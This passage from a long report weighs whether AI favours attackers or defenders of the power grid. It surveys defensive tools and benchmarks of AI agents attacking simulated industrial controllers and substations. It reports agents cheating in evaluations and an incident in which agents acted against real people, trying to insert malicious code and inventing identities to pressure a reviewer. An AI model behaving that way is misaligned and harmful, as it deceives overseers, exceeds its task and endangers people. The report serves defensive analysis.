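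The two kinds of attacker also overlap. The incident responders at Profero attributed the destruction at the Israeli food plant to Cyber Isnaad Front, which they describe as a persona directed by the Iranian state. A government can use a front like this to deny responsibility. AI may make denial a little easier if many groups come to use the same free software, because investigators would then learn less from the tools an intruder leaves behind. They would still have other evidence, such as servers, payments and intelligence from spies.

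Fear of retaliation is also weakest during a war, when retaliation has already begun, as the attacks on Ukraine and those linked to Iran suggest. Planners therefore can't treat *c*, the chance of a common-cause loss, as constant from year to year. If *c* is 0.1% in a peaceful year and 10% in a year of open conflict, and one year in 20 is a conflict year, the long-run average is about 0.6%. That is six times too high for the peaceful years and far too low for the conflict year.

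## The case that defenders gain more from AI

The sceptics' argument about know-how also suggests that AI will help defenders more. A power station's owner has the drawings, settings and operating records that an intruder lacks, and can give them all to an AI model. A model with that information should be more useful than the same model without it.

Owners can also test openly, which intruders can't do. They can have an agent test a spare relay in a workshop, or a power station shut for maintenance, and repeat the test until they understand the result. Repairs also last longer than an intruder's access. Once a manufacturer has removed a flaw and a utility has installed the fix, nobody can use that flaw there again, however good attackers' models become.

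Michael Coe, a vice president of the American Public Power Association, told S&P Global (2026) that "AI is both a shield and a sword" and that utilities and the government would have to produce and install fixes as fast as AI finds flaws. A large utility has engineers who can work on this full time, but a town utility with one computer specialist may have no one who can.

### Finding and repairing flaws

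AI models search for flaws by reading a program's code, identifying where it might go wrong and writing tests to check. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, its testers had the model search open-source libraries, which are free code that programmers build into their products. It found more than 500 serious, previously unknown flaws, according to Axios' *Anthropic's new model is a pro at finding security flaws* (2026). Anthropic sells the model and chose to publicise the result, but a library's maintainers can check each reported flaw themselves.

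Repairing a software library doesn't fix the products that already contain it. CyberScoop's *White House details 'Gold Eagle' clearinghouse for AI cyber threats* points out that many commercial products contain open-source code and few of their makers document it. A utility may therefore not know that it has a flawed library and needs to ask for an update. After hackers exploited a flaw in the logging library Log4j in 2021, government and industry needed months to find and fix the affected products.

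Searching software for flaws is the most mature defensive use of AI, since maintainers have already fixed real flaws found this way. But the evidence comes mostly from general-purpose software, and manufacturers don't publish the code for much of the software in relays and power station controllers. Those manufacturers are best placed to run these searches, and utilities could require them as a condition of purchase.

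### Detecting intrusions

The C2E2 project at Sandia National Laboratories, a US government research centre, aims to alert utilities to attacks in progress and locate them. The Energy Department has funded it since 2024. Sandia Lab News' *Fighting AI with AI to keep the lights on* explains how the team arrived at its design.

The researchers first trained a conventional machine learning model on physical measurements and computer network data to recognise anything abnormal. It kept missing attacks that left the readings within their normal ranges. Georgios Fragkos, who leads the team, spent two months cleaning and organising the data to make such anomalies visible. The model then detected threats with 85% accuracy.

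The team then used large language models for most of this preparation. The language models use the measurements and a written description of the equipment, its location and its connections to produce a clean dataset. A conventional model trained on that dataset detects and locates threats. Training now takes a couple of hours, and accuracy has risen to 95%.

The two figures may not measure the same thing, because Sandia gives the 85% for detection alone, while the Department of Energy's *CESER and Sandia National Lab are Using AI* (2026) gives the 95% for detecting and locating threats. If they are comparable, the share of wrong answers fell by two thirds, from 15% to 5%. The time saved is in setting up the system, not in noticing an attack, but that still matters to a small utility, which could never spare a machine-learning engineer for two months.

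An accuracy of 95% may be too low for a control room because attacks are so rare. Suppose the system checks a site every five minutes, catches 95% of attacks and raises a false alarm in 5% of normal checks. It would produce about 14 false alarms a day. If an attack is under way during one check in 10,000, then

P(attack, given an alarm) = (0.95 × 0.0001) ÷ (0.95 × 0.0001 + 0.05 × 0.9999) ≈ 0.0019

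Only about one alarm in 530 would be real, and staff would soon stop looking at them. For half the alarms to be real, the system could raise only about one false alarm in 10,500 normal checks. Sandia's single figure does not separate false alarms from missed attacks, so C2E2 may do better or worse than this.

Coordinated attacks are easier to recognise if companies pool their alarms. If 30 sites each have a 5% chance of a false alarm in any five-minute period, and those false alarms are independent, ten or more sites will raise one in the same period only about once in eight years. An attack on all 30 would set off about 28 alarms. Such an attack is dangerous because it hits many sites at once, which also makes it stand out, though a storm or a faulty update could trigger many alarms too. Pooling helps most on the day of the attack, when it may be too late to prevent an outage.

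Detecting intruders in the months before an attack helps more, because it limits how many sites they can hold at once. In the earlier example, agents raised the number of sites a team could hold from ten to 100. To bring that limit back to ten by detection alone, defenders would have to remove the team from every site within a month.

C2E2 is still a research project. Fragkos wants to try it at a utility, but the team first plans to study hallucinations, in which a language model invents data. The language models prepare the data the detector learns from, so an invented value could make an attack look normal.

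Sandia is also training AI agents to choose which customers to disconnect during a major contingency. Most defensive uses of AI make an attack less likely to succeed, but better load shedding would shrink the blackout caused by a successful attack or a hurricane.

### Protecting solar, wind and battery plants

Small plants connect to the grid through inverters, devices that convert their output into the alternating current the grid uses. pv magazine's *Solar inverters can detect cyberattacks but no one sees the signal* (2026) reports that software inside the inverter can recognise some attacks on it, but no connection carries the warning to grid operators. "What is missing is not the science," Konstantinou told the magazine. According to the same article, attackers used one known flaw in 2024 to compromise about 800 solar monitoring devices in Japan. An operator who saw only one of them misbehave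 would have had little reason to worry.

Georgia Tech's *Department of Energy Awards $4.2 Million to Guard Power Grid* describes DerGuard, a project the university leads. Researchers first work out which sets of solar panels, batteries and vehicle chargers would cause the grid the most trouble if someone compromised them together. AI tools then look for flaws in those devices first, so that owners can repair them. NERC's low-impact ratings leave out the combined effect of compromising many devices at once.

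The project also shows the owner's advantage. Daniel Molzahn, one of its researchers, said the analysis needs information about both the devices and the surrounding grid, so a utility, or a company that manages many devices, would be best placed to use it. The results would also help an attacker, so whoever holds them would have to guard them.

DerGuard is less mature than its 2024 announcement might suggest. *Securing the Grid's Edge* (Smith, 2026) reports that work began that September and that the partners were still working in laboratories in July 2026. They couldn't copy any one utility's equipment, so they spent several months interviewing people in the industry and built a generic solar plant. The first phase was due to end in September 2026, and the Energy Department had not yet decided on a 12-month extension. Georgia Tech has a separate $4.6 million grant for Phorensics, a tool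 meant to anticipate attacks and to show analysts afterwards which flaws an intruder used.

### Modelling how infrastructures depend on one another

Gas-fired power stations need pipelines, some pipelines need electricity for their compressors, and both the stations and the pipelines need telephone or satellite links. Researchers can model these systems as a network, with a connection wherever one facility needs another, then remove a facility and trace the effects. Such a model should predict events like the 2022 loss of contact with 5,800 German-made wind turbines, provided it includes the satellite network they shared.

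Energy Department officials said in November that AI was helping them model these dependencies and find weaknesses in the grid, according to Federal News Network's *Energy Department leans on AI to harden the grid, military installations* (2026). *Electric Grid*, from the department's Argonne National Laboratory, describes a programme that combines AI with mathematical models and assesses whether the grid can withstand natural and human-made disruptions.

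AI's most useful defensive role in contingency planning could be identifying which grid components might fail together because they share software, suppliers or communications. Planners already know how to simulate the loss of a given set of components, but they lack a list of these sets. AI could help compile one from equipment records and contracts too numerous for people to read.

Predicting dependencies is also the hardest of these uses to measure. A reported flaw can be confirmed or ruled out as soon as someone checks it, but a predicted dependency may go untested for years, until something breaks. Undocumented dependencies are also likely to be missing from the model.

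### Machine-checked proofs

Testing can reveal a flaw in a program but can rarely show that there are none. A program that reads eight bytes can receive about 18 quintillion different inputs. Trying them all at a million tests a second would take about 585,000 years.

In formal verification, someone writes a specification, an exact mathematical statement of what a program must always or never do, and then a proof that the program meets it for every allowed input. A separate program, called a proof checker, verifies each step. AI is well suited to writing these proofs because the checker rejects any proof with a mistake, so nobody has to trust the model that wrote it.

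Until recently such proofs took experts years. In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reported that Claude, in a collaboration with the company Theorem, had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. The proofs cover compiled code, the form of a program that a processor runs. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a news report, says the project turned each library's existing tests into specifications. Claude then proved that the test programs would not crash on any input of up to 64 megabytes. The proofs came to about 180 million lines. Claude also found hundreds of bugs that earlier testing had missed and prepared fixes for them.

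Galois' *You Can't Patch Your Way Out of This* argues that AI-written proofs could free defenders from the race to patch each new flaw. Galois works in formal verification, so it stands to gain if this happens, but the argument is especially strong for shared software. If proofs ruled out four fifths of the usable flaws in the product that 30 plants shared in the earlier example, the chance that all 30 were exposed at once would fall from 5% to about 1%. One manufacturer's proofs would cover every plant, whereas 30 unrelated products would each need their own. AI could therefore make standard equipment safer to buy, as long as defenders use it before attackers do.

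A proof covers only what its specification states. For example, a relay whose software is proven never to crash will still open a breaker for an intruder who has stolen an operator's password. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue that choosing the right specification has become the hard part now that AI does much of the proving. In *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, Keles (2026) is optimistic about formal verification but warns that verified systems can still have bugs.

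The proofs for the 123 libraries also apply only to code compiled for RISC-V, a processor design that few grid devices use, so a manufacturer would need new proofs for its own hardware. The bug fixes should carry over more easily. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* lists three older obstacles: missing tools, especially for old programming languages, the cost of using the tools that exist, and the chance that nobody adopts the verified code. AI mainly lowers the cost. Adoption will be slow because utilities keep grid equipment for decades.

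### Help for small utilities

Whether defenders gain more overall depends partly on whether these tools reach the utilities with the fewest staff. In his executive order of June 2, 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, President Trump told CISA to make it easier for operators such as local utilities to get AI security tools. Where appropriate, these include "covered frontier models", the order's term for models that the director of the National Security Agency judges to have advanced hacking abilities.

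The order also set up a voluntary arrangement under which AI developers can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it, and can work with officials to choose those partners. The order rules out using this arrangement to create a licensing requirement. S&P Global reported that Anthropic had its own version of staged access, limiting its Mythos model to certain groups because of security concerns. Early access gives defenders time to find and repair flaws before attackers have a comparable model. But a small utility benefits directly only if it is selected and has staff who can use the model. It is more likely to benefit indirectly, when its suppliers have early access and send it the fixes.

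Gold Eagle, the software-flaw clearinghouse that the order called for, could help with those fixes. It collects and checks reports of flaws, reduces duplicate scanning and ranks the repairs. The White House (2026) launched it in July and promised patching "at a speed and scale never seen before". CyberScoop reports that the Treasury manages it and that AI models, including Mythos, will search for flaws. *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting* (Jamison, 2026) reports that CISA and the Treasury launched a reporting tool in August that spots duplicates and supports validation.

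Geller's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026) reports that outside experts considered the government's promises overblown but thought Gold Eagle could help organisations decide what to fix first. Gold Eagle cannot compel them to make those fixes. SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) describes it as mainly a coordinating body and says that, at the launch, officials had not explained how it would protect sensitive data.

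Good ranking would help a utility whose only computer specialist faces hundreds of updates. But to rank flaws well for the grid, Gold Eagle would need to know where each product is used. A moderate flaw in a controller at hundreds of solar farms could matter more than a severe one in a rarely used office program. The survey of manufacturers' equipment that NERC suggested to planners would supply some of that information.

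The American Public Power Association's Cybersecurity Accelerator Program, which the Energy Department funds, assesses a public utility's office computers, operational technology and security practices, then awards a gold, platinum or diamond designation. The program is not an AI tool, but it meets a more basic need, because a utility that doesn't know what equipment it has will get little from AI tools.

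CISA is ending six free security assessments for infrastructure operators, Geller reported in September (*CISA scraps 6 free cybersecurity assessments for critical infrastructure operators*, 2026). Tatyana Bolton, who heads the OT Cyber Coalition, an industry group, said "severe budget cuts have forced CISA into a corner". The June order had told CISA to expand its services, subject to available funds. Small utilities may therefore end up with better tools but fewer people to help them act on the results, which weakens the case that AI favors defenders at the sites that are already least protected.

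### New risks from AI in the control room

Every AI tool a utility installs adds software that can be attacked and could make mistakes. Speakers at a June 2026 panel said that modern energy equipment can support automated monitoring and patching but also gives intruders more ways in, according to SC Media's *AI driven energy buildout raises cybersecurity supply chain risks*. Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector* reports that New York has audited its utilities' use of AI and found risk in a "growing dependency".

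Saman Zonouz, who builds grid defences as the leader of DerGuard, calls AI "both a shield and a target for the grid" in Georgia Tech's *GT Cybersecurity Expert Helping to Chart the Future of AI* (2026). His laboratory has shown in several studies that false data can trick AI systems. He thinks nobody can build an AI system that never fails or falls under an attacker's control, so engineers should aim for a grid that keeps operating safely when one does. Contingency planners already take this approach to failures of lines and generators.

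The Department of Energy's research programme covers defence against AI-enabled attacks, defence using AI, and the security of AI itself, according to its *Artificial Intelligence For Operationally Resilient Technologies and Systems*. In April 2026 the department and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory opened the Mjölnir AI Testbed, where utilities and suppliers can upload an AI model for grid planning or operation and run simulated attacks against it. The results indicate how likely the model is to behave unsafely or reveal private data, and how well it performs when something fails, according to the department's *CESER and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory Launch AI Testbed* (2026). Utilities can use these results to compare models before buying one.

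A model that does well on such tests will still make some mistakes, and the harm depends on what the utility lets it do. *TwinGridShield* (Rafy, 2026) proposes a check between an AI agent and the grid's controls. The agent can request only four kinds of action: changing a generator's output, opening a line, disconnecting some customers or doing nothing. Software with no AI in it first simulates the action on a model of the network. If the action would overload a line, split the network or break another set limit, the software blocks it and alerts a person. The check works the same way whether the agent made an error or followed an instruction someone planted in a document.

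Rafy tested this on a small standard network with 14 connection points, five generators and 20 lines and transformers, using a random request generator instead of a real AI agent. In 500 simulated attacks, the generator made 421 unsafe requests. A filter that looked for suspicious wording let 210 of them through, while TwinGridShield let none through.

As Rafy acknowledges, that zero shows only that the software works as designed, because the same network model decided which actions were unsafe and which to block. A second experiment made the model slightly wrong. When customers' actual demand differed from the measurements by up to 20%, the check approved 5.63% of unsafe actions. When lines could carry 20% less than the model assumed, it approved 30.09%, and when they could carry just 5% less, it approved 10.24%. Such errors are plausible, since a line can safely carry less on a hot, still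 day. A utility could build in a margin, but the check would then also block some safe actions.

TwinGridShield also tests one action at a time and does not check whether the grid could survive the next failure. If an agent asked to open one of the three lines carrying 800 MW to the city in the earlier example, the other two would stay just within their limits, and TwinGridShield would approve the request. If a second line then failed, the last one would be overloaded. Rafy lists contingency analysis, which would catch this, as future work.

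AI agents could also become a common cause of failure. If dozens of utilities let the same agent control equipment, one bad update could cause the same mistake at all of them on the same day. A check like TwinGridShield would offer some protection, because each utility would test the agent's requests against a model of its own network, and errors in those models would be mostly unrelated.

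## How AI agents perform in industrial control and power engineering tests

Those who expect more coordinated attacks think an AI agent that gets into a company's network could go on to disrupt its machinery, while sceptics think it would usually get stuck on the way. Until recently, both sides had to argue mostly from what human intruders had managed. In 2026, several groups tested agents directly on simulated company networks, imitation substation devices and real industrial controllers. The best models often succeeded, but nobody was defending the equipment, and all of it was much simpler than a power grid.

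### How quickly agents' hacking skills are improving

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures the length of hacking tasks that AI models can finish on their own. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, which AISI published in May 2026, describes tasks that each require a model to find and use a weakness in a self-contained computer system. AISI timed human experts on more than a third of the tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest. It then estimated the longest task, in human working time, that a model could complete at least 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from September 2025, that length was 16 minutes.

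In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of tasks the best models could complete was doubling every eight months. Three months later, it put the doubling time since late 2024 at 4.7 months. Over a year, feasible tasks would get about 2.8 times longer at the slower rate and nearly six times longer at the faster one.

Two models from April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, then exceeded even the faster trend. Going from 16 minutes to eight hours takes almost five doublings, or about 23 months at 4.7 months each. But Mythos Preview appeared about six months after Sonnet 4.5, and it completed all six of AISI's tasks of eight hours or more on every attempt. This comparison exaggerates the jump because Sonnet 4.5 was not the best model of its day at hacking, and six tasks is a small sample. AISI was unsure whether the two models were a one-off or the start of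 a faster trend.

The longest task in the set takes an expert 12 hours, so the test can barely measure the best models any more. AISI also limits how much text a model can process on each task, which lowers the scores. Without that limit, the models succeeded so often that AISI couldn't calculate a task length. Results from METR, a research non-profit that does similar work on ordinary software tasks, imply a doubling time of 4.2 months.

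AISI's tasks require skills such as attacking websites and reverse engineering (working out how a program behaves without its source code). The trend is therefore much better evidence that agents are improving at breaking into computer systems than that they could manipulate a turbine to achieve an attacker's goal.

### The Cooling Tower range

AISI also has two cyber ranges, in which an agent must link many steps. "The Last Ones" simulates a corporate network of about 20 machines, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete its 32 steps. "Cooling Tower" simulates an attack on an industrial control system and has seven steps. In both, the agent starts with network access and nobody tries to stop it.

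Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the corporate range, in 3 of 10 attempts, but at first it never completed Cooling Tower. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* cautions against drawing strong conclusions from that failure, because the model got stuck in the ordinary office-computing parts of Cooling Tower. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that GPT-5.5 failed in the same parts. These failures therefore don't show whether either model could handle industrial equipment.

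In May, a newer version of Mythos Preview completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts and the corporate range in 6 of 10. In at least three attempts, then, the model got past the office computers and also handled the simulated control system. AISI did not report where the other seven Cooling Tower attempts stopped. With only ten attempts, the true success rate on Cooling Tower could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 65%.

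Even a 7% success rate might be enough for an intruder who can keep trying on an undefended network, but on a defended one, each failed attempt gives staff another chance to notice. AISI's ranges had no security staff and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the results can't show how many of the three successful attempts a competent security team would have stopped.

The ranges are also easier than real networks because their designers built in a route to the goal. A power company's network may contain no usable path, or several that nobody has noticed. *AgentCyberRange* (2026), another benchmark for hacking agents, points out that earlier tests of what an intruder does after getting in have often used small networks and fixed attack paths.

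Between May and late October, AISI listed no blog post devoted to a newer Cooling Tower result, although much stronger models had come out by then. OpenAI announced that one of them, GPT-6 Astra, was its first to reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in the company's own safety rules. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* gives two ways for a model to qualify. It can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help, or it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets from start to finish when given only a broad goal. The description of Astra in Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) matches the first. That would make Astra very good at getting into protected computers, but it would not show that Astra could complete an attack on a power station.

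Outside testing gave similar results. Irregular, a security company that worked with OpenAI on the evaluation, gave Astra 226 challenges involving real systems. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra solved 86, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. Anthropic described Claude Mythos 5.1 and the related Fable 5.1 as having the strongest hacking abilities of any models it had released, but the tests it highlighted mostly involve general-purpose software such as the Firefox browser. It would be surprising if models this much better at hacking did worse than Mythos Preview on Cooling Tower, but it is harder to guess how much better they would do on its industrial part.

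AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July, estimates that open-weight models trail the frontier by four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. Later that month, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot. According to UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), it completed the corporate range once in 10 attempts and reached step 17 on average. The best American models averaged 28.5 steps. Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model from February, had averaged 16, so on this measure Kimi K3 was about five months behind closed models.

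If that gap held for Cooling Tower, an open-weight model able to complete it would arrive between about September and December 2026. But AISI warned that its estimate doesn't predict whether open-weight models will repeat the large jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made, and the Kimi K3 assessment doesn't include a Cooling Tower result. Price is unlikely to stop anyone from trying. AISI estimated that a long attempt at one of its ranges cost $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with the open-weight GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though DeepSeek's model made less progress.

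### Controlling a simulated process

Cooling Tower covers much of the attack path, but mostly the part that runs through ordinary computers. *PLCBench* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested only the last part. Agents received a network connection to an industrial controller and instructions to cause a harmful condition, such as an overfilled tank. The controllers were commercial products from four manufacturers. A computer simulated the tank, responding to the controller's commands and sending back readings.

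The agents knew the controller's address and had a description of the process, but they had to work out how to communicate with that make of controller and which of its stored values mattered. To succeed, an agent had to hold the simulated process in the harmful condition for 30 seconds, within a limit of one hour and 100 actions. The researchers scored each run from separate recordings of the process and ignored the agent's own account.

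Five models each attempted every combination of four controllers and four processes three times, for a total of 240 runs. They succeeded in 75 runs (31%), and GPT-5.5 accounted for about half of the successes.

| Model | Successful runs, out of 48 | Combinations with at least one success, out of 16 | Combinations with three successes, out of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 38 | 16 | 9 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 15 | 10 | 1 |
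| Kimi K2.7 | 9 | 4 | 2 |
| Sonnet 5 | 8 | 5 | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 5 | 3 | 0 |

Most failures happened at one of two stages. In 98 runs, the agent failed to read any data from the controller. In another 62, it changed a value that affected the process but could not cause and sustain the harmful condition. Five runs failed between these two stages.

The early failures support the sceptics' argument that varied equipment protects a grid. Agents could read data from two controllers in almost every run, but from each of the other two in only 12 of 60 runs. When Zhou and colleagues ran all four processes on one software controller with a single, common method of communication, all 60 runs got past the early stage.

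This protection depended heavily on the model, though. With the two difficult controllers, GPT-5.5 read data in 16 of 24 runs and Gemini 3.5 Flash in 8 of 24, while the other three models failed in all 72 of their runs. Because the equipment stopped the best model only a third of the time, the protection will probably not last through many more model releases. Zhou and colleagues concluded that unfamiliar equipment slows agents down but that nobody should rely on it as a security boundary.

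The later failures bear more directly on physical know-how. Overfilling a single tank was fairly easy, and 25 of the 34 runs that affected that process succeeded. The hardest process had four connected tanks, where filling one disturbed the others, and only 11 of 33 runs succeeded. But the physics was hardly an obstacle for the best model, GPT-5.5, which succeeded in 38 of the 40 runs in which it affected any of the processes.

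The test on four connected tanks is the strongest published evidence against the sceptics, but it has some large gaps. The tanks are much simpler than a power station, where operators watch thousands of measurements. The researchers had set up the controllers to accept changes. The protective logic ran inside the same controller that the agent was altering, whereas generators and high-voltage lines usually have separate protection. The test also had no operators, who would probably have intervened if they had seen a tank overfilling.

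Thirty seconds may, however, be too strict a standard for a power grid. Agents pushed the process into an abnormal state for at least five seconds in 115 runs, or 48%. DeepSeek's model did this in 20 runs but held the harmful condition for 30 seconds in only five runs. A brief disturbance is less likely to damage a machine, but it might still make protective equipment shut a generator down. The 48% figure may therefore be a better guide to the risk of a short outage than the 31% figure, which is the better guide to the risk of lasting harm.

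The agents also learned quickly. Runs averaged about half an hour, including the failures, whereas an engineer in the earlier example needed two months to understand each of the ten power stations. Nobody can confidently extrapolate from a tank to a power station, but the agents did learn part of what they needed by experimenting on the target itself. A real intruder who did this might trip the equipment too early or alert the staff.

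Agents succeeded more often when they had more detailed information about the process. In 90 runs with the two easier controllers, they succeeded 38 times. When the researchers repeated those runs with more detailed readings, the agents succeeded 57 times. This supports the argument that an owner with full operating data gets more out of AI than an outsider does. It also makes operating data worth stealing, and Zhou and colleagues suggest that utilities should not automatically let everyone who can see detailed readings change settings.

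Differences between controllers matter as much for contingency planning as the average success rate. GPT-5.5 succeeded in all 12 runs on one make of controller but in only six of 12 on another, so an agent's attempts at sites that share a make would tend to succeed or fail together.

### Digital substations

PLCBench included no grid equipment. *CritBench* (Keppler, Gstür and Hagenmeyer, 2026) tested agents on digital substations, where relays and other devices exchange measurements and commands over a computer network. The three researchers, from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology in Germany, wrote 81 tasks. In 30, the agent had to answer questions about a substation's design files, and in another 30 it had to interpret recorded network traffic. In the other 21, it had to work with a live software imitation of a substation device.

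Five models attempted the tasks in three rounds. GPT-5.1 scored highest, with 86.4% overall, followed by the open-weight Qwen3.5 with 76.6%. The smallest model, GPT-5 nano, scored 43.3%. With only general-purpose tools, the models did worse on the live tasks, though this was less true of GPT-5 nano, which did poorly on everything. Keppler and colleagues then gave them specialised software that handles the technical details of communicating with substation devices.

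| Model | Design files, general tools | Live device, general tools | Live device, specialised tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 95.7% | 60.1% | 98.1% |
| Qwen3.5 | 80.5% | 25.5% | 82.4% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 86.4% | 31.2% | 82.6% |
| GPT-5 mini | 78.3% | 48.3% | 76.6% |
| GPT-5 nano | 46.7% | 39.9% | 57.2% |

The models mostly knew how substations are organised but lacked the ability to act on that knowledge over a series of steps. Specialised tools compensated for much of this weakness. With them, two open-weight models did considerably better on the live tasks than GPT-5.1 did without them. The weakness is the same kind of barrier as the early failures in PLCBench, and it looks just as temporary, because someone has to write such tools only once.

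Keppler and colleagues also report that agents scored poorly on the live tasks with the most serious consequences, such as interfering with protection. This is hard to reconcile with GPT-5.1's score of 98.1%, which amounts to less than one failed task per round of 21 on average. The poor scores probably came mainly from the weaker models and from runs without the specialised tools.

GPT-5.1 dates from November 2025, so CritBench very likely understates what current models can do. Its live tasks also did not simulate power flow, so when an agent opened a circuit breaker, the program recorded that the breaker had opened but not the resulting loss of current or the extra load on other lines.

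### Plans on paper

Frenos tested only planning ability. It gave ten models information about possible industrial targets and asked them to work out the steps to reach a given objective. Sabin reports that the study included nearly 17,000 tests, of which 2,520 were attempts to write a complete attack plan.

Success rates varied widely. Besides the three models that succeeded about 90% of the time, Frenos tested three others that it considered frontier models, and these succeeded in only 17.9% to 31.9% of attempts. The best foreign open-weight model succeeded in 36.2% of attempts, and the best American one in 5.2%.

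Frenos didn't name any of the models, so outsiders can't explain these differences. Some models may have scored low because they refused to help, and those scores would reflect their safety training much more than their ability. Harry Thomas of Frenos said the researchers had used a fairly simple setup and that better supporting software could have raised the scores, which is plausible given CritBench's findings.

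A good written plan is also weak evidence that an attack would achieve its physical goal. In 137 PLCBench runs, agents made a change that affected the process, but in 62 of those they fell short of the goal. A plan that ended with that change might have looked complete. The Frenos figures are better evidence that planning an attack no longer requires an industrial specialist, at least for someone with access to one of the three best models and enough information about the target.

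### Knowledge of the grid

An agent that can stop one generator can cause a P1 event, which planners have prepared for. To judge the combined effect of several losses, it would need to understand how power flows through the network, which is a different skill from operating a device. The design-file tasks in CritBench come closest to testing that understanding. GPT-5.1 got nearly all of them right, so it can read an engineer's description of a substation. But one substation's description doesn't show how much power its lines are carrying or what would happen to neighbouring lines if they failed.

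Researchers study agents' power engineering knowledge separately, as part of ordinary planning work. Examples include the Power Systems Agent Benchmark and Grid-Mind. Simulation software does most of the calculation, while the agent sets up the right cases, runs them and interprets the results. A high score would mean that an agent could save a planner time.

Planning skill is also much less useful without the planner's data. Utilities and grid operators restrict access to their detailed network models, which need constant updates as equipment goes out for repair and demand changes. An outsider's agent might know how to run a contingency study and still get the wrong answer because its network model was out of date. Stealing the data would reduce this problem for an intruder, so a utility's planning files deserve protection as well as its control systems.

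No published test seems to require an agent both to break into industrial control systems and to analyze a power grid. AISI's ranges and PLCBench don't include a grid, CritBench has a substation device but no network around it, and planning benchmarks give the agent its data, so it doesn't have to break in. PLCBench combines a live agent, a real controller, a reacting process and an independent check of the physical result. Zhou and colleagues compared eight earlier systems and found none that combined all four.

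The missing combination matters less for some attacks than for others. The 2015 intruders in Ukraine only had to disconnect substations, which did not require studying power flows. An attacker who wanted the failure to spread would need to know much more about the network. The tests so far make disconnecting substations look more feasible for agents than it did a year ago, but they provide almost no evidence about whether agents could cause a spreading failure.

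### A test that could settle the argument

A more convincing test would start the agent in an office network, where intruders usually start, with no planted route to the control systems. Security staff would be looking for the agent and could remove it. The test would use real control equipment from several manufacturers, connected to a simulated grid with its own relays, reserves and operators. The agent would have to affect several sites in the same period.

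Paul Shaver of the security company Armadin told Sabin that agents can already explore a network without necessarily triggering alerts, while the NCSC finds that the frameworks attackers currently use are noisy. Both could be right if quiet agents are possible but few attackers bother to build them. AISI has said that it is developing ranges with active defences, including monitoring and real-time incident response, which would show how long an agent can stay hidden when it tries to.

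The best measure of success would be the share of supply that customers lose, and for how long, after relays and operators have responded. The simulated grid should record this, because AISI has found cheating in all of its cyber evaluations and testers can't rely on an agent's own report that it reached the goal.

They would also need to isolate the test completely. In July 2026, during a routine AISI exercise with internet access, agents took 19 actions against real people and organisations without being told to. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) attributes 17 to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two to GPT-5.6 Sol, in 10 of 122 runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented false identities to pressure the reviewer, who refused. AISI found no resulting harm. It had switched off the developers' misuse filters for the exercise, and in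 some runs a faulty prompt made the agent believe that the task had no legitimate solution. An agent that behaved this way while connected to a working substation would be far more dangerous. PLCBench avoided this risk by using an isolated network and simulated machinery.

If agents repeatedly cut off customers at several defended sites at once, it would be very hard to go on arguing that attackers' lack of know-how protects the grid. Failure would be harder to interpret, because an attacker using agents can afford to fail often. The October campaign that CrowdStrike tracked had a success rate of about 4.5%. If agents had the same chance of disrupting a defended power company, ten attempts in a row would all fail 63% of the time. To rule out a success rate that high with 95% confidence, testers would need 66 straight failures:

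(1 − 0.045)^66 ≈ 0.048

At $85 an attempt, the AI for those 66 runs would cost less than $6,000. Building the range and paying people to defend it would cost far more, which may be why nobody has published such a test.

The reasons for any failures would also matter. If agents failed mostly because security staff caught them, the result would apply to large utilities with staff watching around the clock, but much less to a town utility with one computer specialist. If agents got past the staff but still couldn't disrupt supply at enough sites, because the equipment was too unfamiliar or the grid made up the losses, the result would also be somewhat reassuring for smaller utilities.

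## Would a coordinated attack exceed the grid's margins?

If an AI agent disconnects several sites on the same day, the rest of the network may make up the loss, as it did when gunmen disabled the Metcalf substation, or the loss may spread and cause a blackout. Those who doubt that it would spread point to the spare capacity that N-1 planning leaves in the grid. Others reply that planners sized this capacity for one or two failures.

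The grid often has more spare capacity than the N-1 rule requires. In the earlier example, three 400 MW lines could deliver 800 MW to a city under that rule. On a mild night the city might need only 350 MW, so one line could carry the full load if the other two failed at once.

The number of sites attacked is also a poor guide to the size of the disturbance. Thirty 20 MW solar farms produce at most 600 MW, which is less than one large nuclear unit, and grid operators hold reserves for the sudden loss of such a unit. Hacking all 30 could therefore cause a smaller disturbance than a worn bearing that shuts down one large turbine. But this comparison covers only megawatts, and power plants also help control voltage, which is very important.

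### Two studies of N-1 grids

Control rooms use software to check which single failures would overload a line and to calculate how much each generator should produce. The software depends on measurements from across the network. Earlier research had suggested that an attacker could falsify these measurements and cause the software to overload a line.

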